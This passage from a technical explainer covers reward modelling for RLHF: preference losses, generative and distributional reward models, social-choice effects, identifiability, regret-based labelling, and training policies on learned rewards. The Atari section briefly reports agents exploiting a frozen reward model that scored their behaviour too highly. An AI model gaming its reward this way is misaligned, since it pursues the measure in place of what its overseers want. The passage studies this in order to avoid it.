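Developers have tried many variations on this loss, and none has become standard. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference in scores. The margin was larger for stronger preferences, so a strongly preferred response had to outscore the other by more to reach the same loss. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale. When labellers rank several responses, InstructGPT's loss divides by the number of pairs so that a ranking of nine responses doesn't count six times as much as a ranking of four. The loss for Starling, another early chatbot, instead uses the probability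 of the whole ranking, treating it as a choice of the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Sun and colleagues question whether the formula is needed. To pick the best response, a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison can do that too. They tested both approaches in over 12,000 runs and found the classifier a workable and more flexible alternative. They also see no inherent reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. The robot's labeller had already done something similar when comparing segments that began in different places.

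Two other kinds of reward model don't use comparisons. An *outcome reward model* learns from answers marked correct or incorrect and estimates at every token whether the final answer will be correct. A *process reward model* scores each step of a chain of reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. Training it on labels for each step avoids having to infer step scores from whether the final answer was correct, but someone has to check every step.

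### Writing a judgement before scoring

A single score can be right for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a dataset in which the better responses tend to be detailed or polite. A reward model fitted to this dataset may then reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. The confusion between metres and bumps in the robot example is the same problem on a smaller scale.

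*Generative reward models* are language models meant to reduce this problem by writing an assessment of a response before giving a verdict. Writing the assessment lets them check a calculation or trace a piece of code. Some compare two responses and pick the better one, while others score one response at a time. *IRPM* (2026) trains a model of the single-response kind from ordinary preference labels. The model writes several critiques of each response, each ending in a score, and the scores vary with the critiques. Training rewards a critique of the chosen response when its score is higher than the rejected response's scores, and a critique of the rejected response when its score is lower than the chosen response's scores.

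A model can give a correct verdict with an unsound critique. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models trained only on the verdict did not reliably learn to recognise correct code. Models rewarded only for their reasoning gave verdicts that contradicted their own critiques. The solution was to multiply a reward for the reasoning by a reward for the verdict, so a model gets no reward unless both are good.

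Whether generative models are more accurate depends on the test. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reproduces DeepSeek's results for two 27-billion-parameter models, one with a single-number output and one that writes critiques. On four benchmarks, which count how often a model favours the better response, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Single number | Written critique |
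|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.9 |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |

Single-number models have also kept improving. In figures collected by *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), a newer model with 8 billion parameters averages 83.2 on three benchmarks, compared with 76.9 for an older model with 27 billion parameters from the same series. Single-number models are also much faster, because they produce a number instead of paragraphs. Reinforcement learning may need millions of scores, so *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* combines both kinds of model. *Z-Reward* (2026), a system for judging generated images, uses a slow reasoning model to train a fast one that scores directly.

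### Predicting a distribution of scores

A single number also can't distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that people either love or hate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has the reward model assign a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The predicted chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's.

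Suppose responses are scored from 1 to 3. One response has a 50 per cent chance of a 1 and a 50 per cent chance of a 3, while another is certain to get a 2. Each is equally likely to beat the other, so a Bradley-Terry model would give them the same score. A model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response can also show that people disagree about the first response. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which all the distributions have the same particular shape and differ only in position.

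A 32-billion-parameter version of this design averaged 74.2 on the four benchmarks, compared with 69.9 for DeepSeek's critique-writing model. The two models started from different language models, so the gain may not come from the distributions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also tested a 72-billion-parameter version, which did slightly worse at 73.1.

### When labellers don't share one scale

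Sun and colleagues spell out the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry formula. Every response has a fixed true value. Each labeller perceives that value plus a personal bias, and chooses the response that looks better. The difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution, with the same spread for every pair. (A normal distribution would give Thurstone's model instead.) Under these assumptions, labellers disagree only because they make random errors in judging the same true values.

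If the labelers really want different things, fitting the reward model works like a vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every item, the fitted scores rank items by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each item by its average probability of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative.

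The result can depend on which alternatives happen to be in the data. Suppose that labellers compare a fast drive that clips a chair, a slow clean drive, and a drive that stops halfway. Seventy per cent of them rank the three in that order. The other 30 per cent hate bumps and rank them slow, stopped, fast. Now add a second, almost identical recording of the stopped drive, with labellers evenly split between the two copies:

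| Drive | Borda count, three drives | Borda count with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, clips a chair | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Slow, clean | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Stops halfway | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The slow drive moves into first place, although nobody has changed their mind and 70 per cent still prefer the fast one. Such duplicates are common, because an untrained robot produces many nearly identical dull clips and a language model produces many paraphrases of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to items with many close neighbours, but the results depend on how similarity is measured.

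A real reward model uses the same weights to score every item, rather than fitting each score separately, so those weights have to fit all the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model, like the robot's, can therefore rank two responses the wrong way round even if every labeller agrees about them. This can happen when other comparisons, with larger differences in their features, outweigh the unanimous one. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), reweighting the loss can rule it out.

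A developer who suspects that labellers fall into distinct groups can fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one per group. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, warn that such mixtures are hard to analyse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise labels alone cannot identify the groups and that rankings of three or more responses are needed, but Halpern and colleagues describe a result in which two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions. Either way, the triple (σ¹, σ², μ) does not include who gave each label, so it makes sense to record that too.

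### When preferences go round in circles

A single score also forces preferences into a consistent order. If people usually prefer A to B and B to C, the formula requires them to prefer A to C at least as strongly as in either of those comparisons. No set of scores can therefore describe a cycle, where people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A group can have such a cycle even when each member is consistent, since a different majority can hold each preference. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of labellers grows. However, the proof applies to a mathematical model of preferences, and a cycle among a few poor responses may not matter much.

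Predicting the winner of each pair directly, without scores, avoids the restriction but takes more data. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so there are 45 separate probabilities to estimate, whereas the Bradley-Terry model has only nine free numbers, as Fang and colleagues' formula shows. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) also points out that a score for one response draws on its comparisons with all the others, while an unrestricted estimate for a pair uses only that pair's labels. With few labels, a slightly wrong model can predict better than a more flexible one because it pools data across pairs.

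In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that if the data don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting still finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation. In a simulation, as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they did not. Part of that 6.6-point error would remain with any amount of data.

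The Bradley-Terry model is suitable if the preferred and rejected responses could have come from two independent sources, one good and one bad. It may not fit if someone made the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then closely linked.

Even when the model fits, the pairs have to cover the differences that will matter later. If none of the robot's pairs differed in bumps, the labels would not reveal w₂, however many there were. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by training a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and evaluating all four models on general instructions from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Two safety datasets, which covered the test comparisons poorly, gave accuracies of 74.0 and 74.8 per cent. SHP, which had the broadest coverage, gave 78.4 per cent. UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave the highest accuracy, 82.2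 per cent. They had less coverage than SHP, but the scores of the two responses in each pair differed more.

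## What a preference reveals about the reward and what it leaves open

A reward model can predict every label correctly and still train a robot to avoid the far wall. More labels may not fix this, because different reward functions can make exactly the same predictions about every comparison. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it. A reward function learned from comparisons usually isn't fully identifiable, so it matters in practice whether the functions that fit the labels equally well also lead to the same behaviour.

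### A constant that the labels can't reveal

Adding the same number, c, to the reward for every step raises the partial return of a three-step segment by 3c. If both segments in a pair have three steps, both partial returns rise by 3c and the difference between them doesn't change. The logistic formula uses only that difference, so every predicted choice stays the same.

Adding a constant to every step's reward can nevertheless change which behaviour is best. Suppose the robot has two routes to the far wall, one of 4 steps and one of 10, and every step has a reward of −1. The returns are −4 and −10, so the short route is better. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes the returns to +4 and +10, so the long route becomes better, and wandering until time runs out is better still. Labels on pairs of equal-length segments cannot distinguish between these two reward functions.

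The robot's reward model avoids the problem because it has no constant term. If it had one, as a third weight w₀ multiplied by the number of steps, the gradient for w₀ would be 0.881 · (3 − 3) = 0 because segments A and B both have three steps. Fitting would therefore leave w₀ at its initial value. A neural network can easily represent such a constant, and its value may depend on little more than the network's random initialization.

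If every episode has the same length, the constant c does no harm, because it raises every policy's return equally. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suspect that this is one reason researchers often fix the length of episodes, as Christiano and colleagues did when they removed the endings. Researchers can also keep the endings and show people some segments that finish early. If the robot reaches the wall after one step, the other two steps of its segment have a reward of 0. Adding c then raises that segment's partial return by c and a full segment's by 3c, so labels that compare the two help to determine c.

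In language models, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since labellers normally compare responses to the same prompt. This doesn't affect which of several responses to one prompt scores highest. But if a reward model gives 3 to a poem and 2 to a proof written for a different prompt, the labels alone provide no reason to think the poem is better.

Pukdee and colleagues show that when the preferred and rejected responses come from two independent sources, a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among preferred responses to its frequency among rejected ones. A response that is three times as common among preferred responses as among rejected ones scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If a developer builds pairs by taking the good response from a strong model and the bad one from a weak model, the score will therefore measure how typical a response is of the strong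 model, including its habits of layout and phrasing, whether or not people like them.

### Labellers who never make mistakes

Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it pushes every predicted probability that a labeller will prefer one segment to another further from 0.5. A labeller's mistakes therefore help show how large the differences in reward are. Someone who often picks the worse of two segments probably sees little difference between them. If the labeller never makes a mistake, the choices reveal only the order of the segments, and the best policy can also depend on the size of the differences.

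Suppose an agent can accept or refuse a gamble. Refusing gives 0. Accepting gives +11 or −10 with even odds, an average of +0.5, so the agent should accept. If winning gives only +9, the average is −0.5 and the agent should refuse. A labeller who always prefers the higher partial return ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing in both cases, so the labels are the same even though the best policy differs. Knox and colleagues use this example to prove that even infinitely many noise-free labels based on partial return can leave the best policy undetermined.

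Some noise in the labeller's choices solves the problem in principle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labeller would wrongly prefer refusing over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. Measuring such low error rates would take more labels than anyone is going to collect. A labeller ten times less sensitive to reward would prefer winning 75 per cent of the time when the prize is 11 and 71 per cent when it is 9. Even then, it would take many hundreds of comparisons of the same two outcomes to tell which prize was on offer.

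The problem can also arise when nothing is random. Suppose a robot can push through a chair in one step, for a reward of −3, or drive round it in two steps. If each step of the detour has a reward of −1, the detour totals −2 and is better. If each has a reward of −2, the detour totals −4 and pushing through is better. A labeller who compares single steps without error prefers a detour step to the collision in both cases, so the labels don't show which route is better. Knox and colleagues show how to construct a case like this for segments of any fixed length.

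Comparisons of one-step segments also can't reveal the discount factor γ, even with noisy labels. γ reduces the reward of later steps, and a one-step segment has none, so its partial return is the same whether γ is 0.9 or 0.5. Yet the agent's best choice can depend on γ. If an agent can take one point immediately or two points after three steps, it should wait when γ is 0.9, because the two points are worth 1.46 points now, but not when γ is 0.5, because they are worth only 0.25. For a chatbot, a whole response usually counts as one step, so this limitation applies to most reward models in use.

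### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out these limits for the general case in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each source of data, they ask which changes to a reward function would leave the data unchanged, and which would leave the best policies unchanged. A source is good enough for training a policy if every change that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the best policies unchanged.

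The strongest result from Skalse and colleagues is that if people choose by the Bradley-Terry model and compare every possible pair of segments, the probabilities determine the whole reward function, except for steps that can never happen. This differs from the example of the two routes because Skalse and colleagues allow segments of any length, including an empty one with a return of 0. Comparing a single step with an empty segment shows whether the step's reward is above or below zero, which reveals the constant. The comparison is a theoretical device, because few labellers would know how to choose between a clip and no clip.

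Comparisons of complete runs leave more of the reward undetermined. They can't reveal *potential shaping*, which assigns each state a number, its potential, then rewards the agent when its potential rises from one step to the next and penalises it when it falls. For example, suppose a robot is crossing a six-metre room and its potential is minus its distance in metres from the far wall. It gains a point for each metre forwards and loses one for each metre back. Every complete crossing adds 6 points in total, whatever route the robot takes, so the shaping doesn't affect comparisons between crossings. It doesn't change which policy is best either, so it is safe to leave undetermined.

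Skalse and colleagues find that most common sources of data determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where people supplied the data, but noise-free comparisons do not, because of cases like the gamble. Their analysis also contains a remedy, which is to have people compare lotteries (sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities). A labeller who prefers the gamble to refusing it reveals that the prize is large enough to justify the risk. But a video clip shows only one outcome, so someone would have to describe the odds or show a representative set of clips.

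These results assume unlimited data and labellers who behave exactly as the formula predicts. Later work has applied the same approach to other kinds of feedback. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) allows four possible answers to each comparison. It finds all the reward functions that would produce the same answers, then derives what guarantees still hold for the resulting policy.

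Some reward models predict a distribution of scores for each response, so they must learn its spread as well as its average. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairwise preferences cannot determine both. For instance, doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves every response's chance of beating every other the same. The paper's solution is to also ask whether a single response clears each of two fixed standards. Suppose the standards are scores of 0 and 1, and a response clears the first 84 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. If its scores follow a normal distribution, their average and spread must both be 1.

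### Judging a segment by its regret

So far we have assumed that people judge a segment by the rewards inside it. Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that labellers will split evenly between them, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

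*Regret* captures the difference. It depends on the *value* of a state, written V\*, which is the highest expected return that an agent could still get from there. The regret of an action is the value of the state minus the expected return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. The regret of a segment is the sum over its actions. If nothing in the environment happens by chance, the sum simplifies to

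regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)].

| | Partial return | V\*(start) | V\*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The regret model applies the same logistic function to regrets instead of partial returns. The probability of choosing the first segment is the logistic function of 4 − 0, or 0.98, compared with 0.5 under the standard model.

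The standard model and the regret model can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one segment in which a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes such a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the first segment. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the second, because the first car is now almost certain to crash and its segment therefore has much higher regret.

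The standard model and the regret model both predict a preference for segment B over segment A, but with different probabilities. In this example, the robot earns one point per metre towards the far wall and loses three per bump. Both segments begin at the door, with plenty of time left and a clear way round the chair, so the value at the door is 6. Segment A has a partial return of 0 and ends three metres from the wall, so its regret is 6 − (0 + 3) = 3. Segment B has a partial return of 1 and ends five metres away, so its regret is 6 − (1 + 5) = 0. The probability of preferring B is 0.73 under the standard model and 0.95 under the regret model, which is higher because the robot can still earn the points it didn't earn while turning for two steps.

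People seem to judge unfinished reasoning in a similar way. Half a proof has received no reward yet, but a reader can often tell whether it is likely to work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished work by imagining how it will probably continue, and a sum of the rewards so far does not include that likely continuation.

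### Good decisions and good luck

When chance is involved, a labeller can judge either the decision or how it turned out. Regret measures the decision. The *change in expected return* measures the outcome, including what it makes possible later:

change = partial return + V\*(end) − V\*(start).

This equals the regret with its sign reversed unless chance affects the outcome. The two can then differ, as they do in the gamble with a prize of 11. The value before the gamble is 0.5, since accepting is the best choice, and no further reward follows.

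| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts and wins | 11 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Accepts and loses | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Refuses | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Judged by regret, winning and losing are equally good, because the agent made the right decision in both segments. If the prize falls to 9, refusing has a regret of 0 and accepting has a regret of 0.5, so the preference reverses. A labeller who judges by regret would therefore reveal whether the gamble is worth taking, even if they never made an error. People may not judge this way after watching someone lose ten points. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way and that instructions can influence which they choose.

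Researchers have proposed other models between partial return and regret. The *bootstrapped return*, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) takes from earlier work by Marklund and Van Roy, adds the value of the final state to the partial return without subtracting the value of the first. If both segments start in the same state, it makes the same predictions as the change in expected return. Assmus and colleagues argue that calculating regret requires a labeller to know how the environment responds to every action, while their own model needs only a guess about what follows the segment, which people can often make from the clip.

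### A test with a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the partial return and regret models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants watched a van move on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. It lost one point for each move on an ordinary road and two on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers taught participants these rewards as sums of money and had them drive the van themselves. Because everyone knew the true reward, the researchers could calculate what each model predicted for every pair of segments.

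Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss on held-out labels was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the choices people actually made. Regret is clearly better than partial return, but neither comes close to predicting what a particular person will choose.

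A second analysis supports the idea that people consider more than the rewards in the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position. The correlations were about 0.3 or higher and very unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference mattered less for the policies. The researchers split the preferences into training sets of equal size, fitted a reward function to each and computed the best policy for it. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is perfect. Both models always produced near-optimal policies with about 180 or more preferences per set, but the regret model did so more often with about 90 or fewer.

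That result makes partial return look better than it is, though, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help it, and without this batch its policies were worse than random movement. But the regret model takes a lot of computation to fit. Regret depends on the value of each state, which changes whenever the reward function does, so the procedure has to keep re-estimating the return from the best possible behaviour. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that works for small grids where the reward is a weighted sum of six features. They left larger tasks and neural networks to later work.

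Most simulated labellers choose by partial return, so experiments that use them can't detect this mismatch. For this reason, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had their labellers compare complete runs.

### Why regret labels identify the best policies

Knox and colleagues also prove that regret labels are more informative than partial return labels. They call a preference model identifiable if, given infinitely many labels on every pair of segments of some length, any reward function that best fits the labels has the same optimal policies as the true one. The regret model is identifiable, but the partial return model can fail to be, as the examples with the constant, the gamble and the one-step segments show.

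The proof starts with a reward function that best fits infinitely many labels. This function must reproduce every choice probability, so it ranks all segments by regret in the same order as the true reward. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal, so the top-ranked segments are those with only optimal actions. The ranking covers every possible segment, so each optimal action appears in at least one top-ranked segment. Both reward functions therefore have the same optimal actions in every state, and so the same optimal policies.

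The argument only needs labellers to be more likely to choose the segment with the lower regret, and to split evenly when the regrets are equal. It therefore doesn't depend on the logistic formula, and it holds even if labellers never make mistakes. It also shows why preferences can reveal a constant added to the reward here. In the example with the goal five steps away, adding 2 to the reward for every step would make it better to delay reaching the goal. Moving away would then no longer have the higher regret, so labellers who preferred moving towards the goal would contradict the altered reward.

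However, the theorem guarantees the right policies only in the environment where people gave their labels. Skalse and colleagues prove that if one can calculate a set of data from the expected returns of actions, as one can for regret, it may leave the reward almost unconstrained in an environment that behaves differently. Suppose an action leaves the robot on a mat or on bare tiles with even odds. Rewards of 4 and 0 give the same average as rewards of 2 and 2, so regret labels can't tell them apart. In a room where the same action always leads to the mat, one reward function gives 4 and the other gives 2. A team that collects regret labels in a simulator should therefore be careful about reusing the reward on a real robot. (This result assumes that the reward can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.)

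### Changing the labellers instead of the model

If the assumed preference model doesn't match how labellers choose, researchers can also try to change how they choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways of doing this in the delivery task. In each experiment, a control group compared segments as usual, while other groups were nudged towards choosing by partial return or regret. The aim was to change how people turned their goals into choices without changing the goals themselves.

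In the first experiment, people saw each segment's partial return or regret on the screen but weren't told to use it. Each group had about 40 people. In the second, ten people per group learned to calculate one of the quantities and practised with feedback before comparing segments for the study. The third changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" These groups had nine people each.

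Another experiment tested whether training carries over to a new task. People learned the rule with the van and then judged a spaceship crossing a different grid with different rewards. The table gives the percentage of choices that agreed with the intended model, first for the control group and then for the group that received the nudge.

| Method | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
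| Training, same task | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, new task | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Displaying the quantity worked well for both models, but it requires already knowing the true reward, which makes learning it unnecessary. Training in the same task has the same drawback. The spaceship task and the reworded question are closer to real use, and in those cases only the attempts to steer people towards partial return clearly worked.

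The researchers attribute the failure of regret training to fatigue. On a seven-point scale, the regret group rated the difficulty of concentrating at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the partial return group. They also rated their own skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 against 6.0. Dislike of the rule was not the problem, since they agreed with it more than the partial return group did, at 6.6 against 4.8. Training may also have had little room to raise agreement with regret, because the spaceship control group already agreed with it 72.9 per cent of the time, and training in the original task had raised agreement only to 75.4 per cent. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge decisions by intuition instead of arithmetic.

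Getting people to follow the assumed model more closely didn't always produce better policies. In the original task, people trained to use partial return gave labels that fit the partial return model better than the control group's, but those labels led to near-optimal policies less often. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problem. The more closely labels follow partial return, the more they omit what partial return can't reveal about the reward. Regret training led to better policies in both tasks, even the one where it hadn't measurably changed people's choices. The improvement in that task is hard to explain and may be due to chance, with groups of ten.

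The groups may also have differed because of who was excluded. To get ten usable participants per group in the same-task training experiment, the researchers excluded nine people each from the control and partial return groups for failing checks of understanding or attention, but only one from the regret group. In the experiment on questions, they excluded 33 of 60 people. The large effects of displaying or teaching a quantity probably don't depend on these exclusions, but a difference of a few points might.

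A final version added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that regret no longer equalled the change in expected return. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return. It did not significantly affect whether they judged this way, but it brought their choices significantly closer to the regret model. A labelling team that rewords its question should therefore measure the effect of the new wording before relying on it.

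### Why the standard assumption often works anyway

If people judge by regret, the success of reward models fitted under the partial return assumption needs explaining. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The partial return and regret models of preference both add up a number for each step in a segment, then put the difference between the two segments' sums into the logistic function. When the labels come from regret, the number that fits best is the negative of each step's regret, known as the *optimal advantage*. The fitting procedure therefore learns the optimal advantage, and the designer mistakes it for the reward.

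The advantage function works surprisingly well as a reward. In the example with the goal five steps away, each step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and each step away has an advantage of −2. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so a policy that maximises the sum takes the best actions, just as it would under the true reward. The policy doesn't need to look ahead, and the discount factor doesn't matter, because each action's score already includes its effect on the future. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) cites this result as grounds for using the standard model on regret-based labels, although it uses a method that learns the policy directly.

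A learned advantage is only approximate, however, and the undetermined constant matters again. Adding 1.5 to every step in the same example gives a step towards the goal a score of 1.5 and a step away a score of −0.5. Going back and forth then gains a point per round trip, so the best policy never reaches the goal. If the constant instead makes every such loop lose points, the policy will end the episode as soon as it can, even in a task where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned scores as rewards with simply taking the highest-scoring action at each step. The two methods differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, whether loops gained or lost points correctly predicted which method would do better. Including steps after the end of an episode, with a reward of 0, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

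For chatbots, this interpretation offers an explanation of why developers usually train the model to maximise the score of its next response, even though a conversation has many turns. Under the partial return model, this amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, a decision Knox and colleagues call unexplained. If labellers judge by regret, their choices already reflect how a response affects the rest of the conversation, so picking the response with the highest score is correct. The training program is the same under both interpretations. This is a plausible account of why the standard method works, but the experiments behind it used small grids and simulated labels, and none had people judge conversations. Knox and colleagues also warn against taking it as a reason to trust the partial return model.

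### When preferring the better decision gives a worse policy

Regret compares each action with the best possible behaviour afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* objects that the agent being trained may not be able to behave that well, and uses a road along a cliff as an example.

Suppose the 4-step route from earlier runs along a cliff and a fall subtracts 50 points. A perfect driver never falls, so its return is −4 on the short route and −10 on the long one, and choosing the long one has a regret of 6. A labeller who judges by regret will almost always prefer the short route. But if the trained agent falls one time in five, its average return on the short route is −4 − 10 = −14, which is worse than the −10 it would get on the long one. The short route is better only for an agent that falls less than 12 per cent of the time.

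The paper therefore proposes a preference model in which people judge a segment by what they believe the agent will do next. It bounds how much worse the final policy can be in terms of how far those beliefs are from an ideal set. In the paper's human study, participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities affected their preferences. This suggests an easy improvement: telling labellers how competent the agent is. It also means that the right label for a pair can change during training. For example, a label that steered an unskilled early policy away from the cliff may hold back a later one that can drive the road safely.

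## Training the policy on the learned reward

To train the policy, a program computes r̂ from the robot's observation and action at each step and gives the result to the reinforcement learning algorithm in place of the environment's reward.

Suppose that the robot tries two ways of crossing the room. In a fast run it covers 6 metres in the time allowed and hits two chairs. In a careful run it covers 4 metres and hits nothing. The reward model's starting weights favour the fast run, but after one step of fitting to the labeller's preference for segment B, the weights favour the careful one:

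| Weights (metres, bumps) | Fast run | Careful run |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| (0.119, −0.440) | −0.17 | 0.48 |

*Policy gradient* algorithms use scores like these to change the policy's behaviour by comparing each run's score with the average. If the policy produces both runs equally often, the average under the new weights is 0.155. The careful run scores 0.32 above that and the fast run 0.32 below it, so the algorithm makes the careful run's actions more likely and the fast run's less likely. Standing still would score 0, which is also higher than the fast run's score, so a policy that never tries the careful route may learn to stand still.

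Christiano and colleagues used two algorithms of this type. For Atari games they used *advantage actor-critic*, in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict the average return from each situation. For simulated robots they used *trust region policy optimisation*, which limits how much the policy can change in one update. They kept the usual settings for both, except that for the robots they changed the size of the *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for varied actions. Without enough variety, a policy may keep producing the same movements when the reward changes.

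### A reward that changes during training

The reward changes every time fitting adjusts the weights. A second fitting step on the same label would lower the careful run's score from 0.48 to −1.32. Standing still would then be the best option until fitting to other labels corrected the weight on metres. Christiano and colleagues preferred policy gradient methods because these had already worked with changing rewards elsewhere.

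Other algorithms can also handle a reward model that changes during training. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used one that learns from a large store of past experience. Stored rewards would soon be out of date, so they stored only what the agent saw and did. The current reward model then recalculated the reward each time the algorithm reused an experience.

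People have to keep labeling segments throughout training because the policy keeps reaching new situations. A robot that moves at random rarely gets past the first chair, so its segments contain no evidence about driving near the far wall. When a better policy gets there, the reward model has to extrapolate from segments recorded elsewhere.

The 2017 schedule tried to provide a usable reward model early and still correct it later. For Atari, the first 500 labels came from an untrained policy, as a quarter of the robots' labels did, and the reward model made 200 passes through those 500 before the policy began to learn, to reduce the risk of teaching the policy something it could not unlearn. After T frames of training, the program requested labels at a rate proportional to

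c / (T + c),

with c set to 2 million for the robots and 5 million for Atari. The Atari rate therefore fell to half its initial value after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million.

### Labels gathered only at the start

To test whether labels had to be collected throughout training, Christiano and colleagues collected them all from a program at the beginning, then trained the policy on the resulting reward model. The policies did poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so extremely long rallies repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence about losing but little about winning.

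Training a new policy on an existing reward model can be risky, because the labels collected during the earlier policy's training may not be enough either. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them from scratch. This did not work significantly better in any game than learning the policy and reward model together. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the new agents found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. When labelling continued during training, people could mark the bad behaviour down as soon as it became common. Such overoptimisation needs separate tests.

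For language models, the need for fresh labels depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* compared the two approaches in 2019. When the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, policies trained on early labels did as well as those trained on continuous ones. For summaries, continuous labelling did better on 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles, with 60,000 labels either way. (The paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for Reddit.) Results varied a lot between training runs, and the researchers could do only a few, so some of this gap may be noise.

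Continuous labelling was also hard to run. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy stopped all three, and by the time the labelling company noticed a careless worker, some of that person's labels had already gone into training. The researchers planned to work in batches from then on: collect labels, fit the reward model, train the policy with the reward model frozen, then collect labels on the new policy and repeat.

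*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training *offline* when it uses a fixed set of labels and *online* when it collects more labels along the way. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), the main argument for online training is that a fixed dataset limits learning to the behaviour it covers.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind, updating both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their best version matched offline training on 200,000. That version also picked the pairs of responses on which its reward estimates disagreed most, so the tenfold reduction comes from both changes. They project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices by extrapolating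 a fitted curve well beyond their data.

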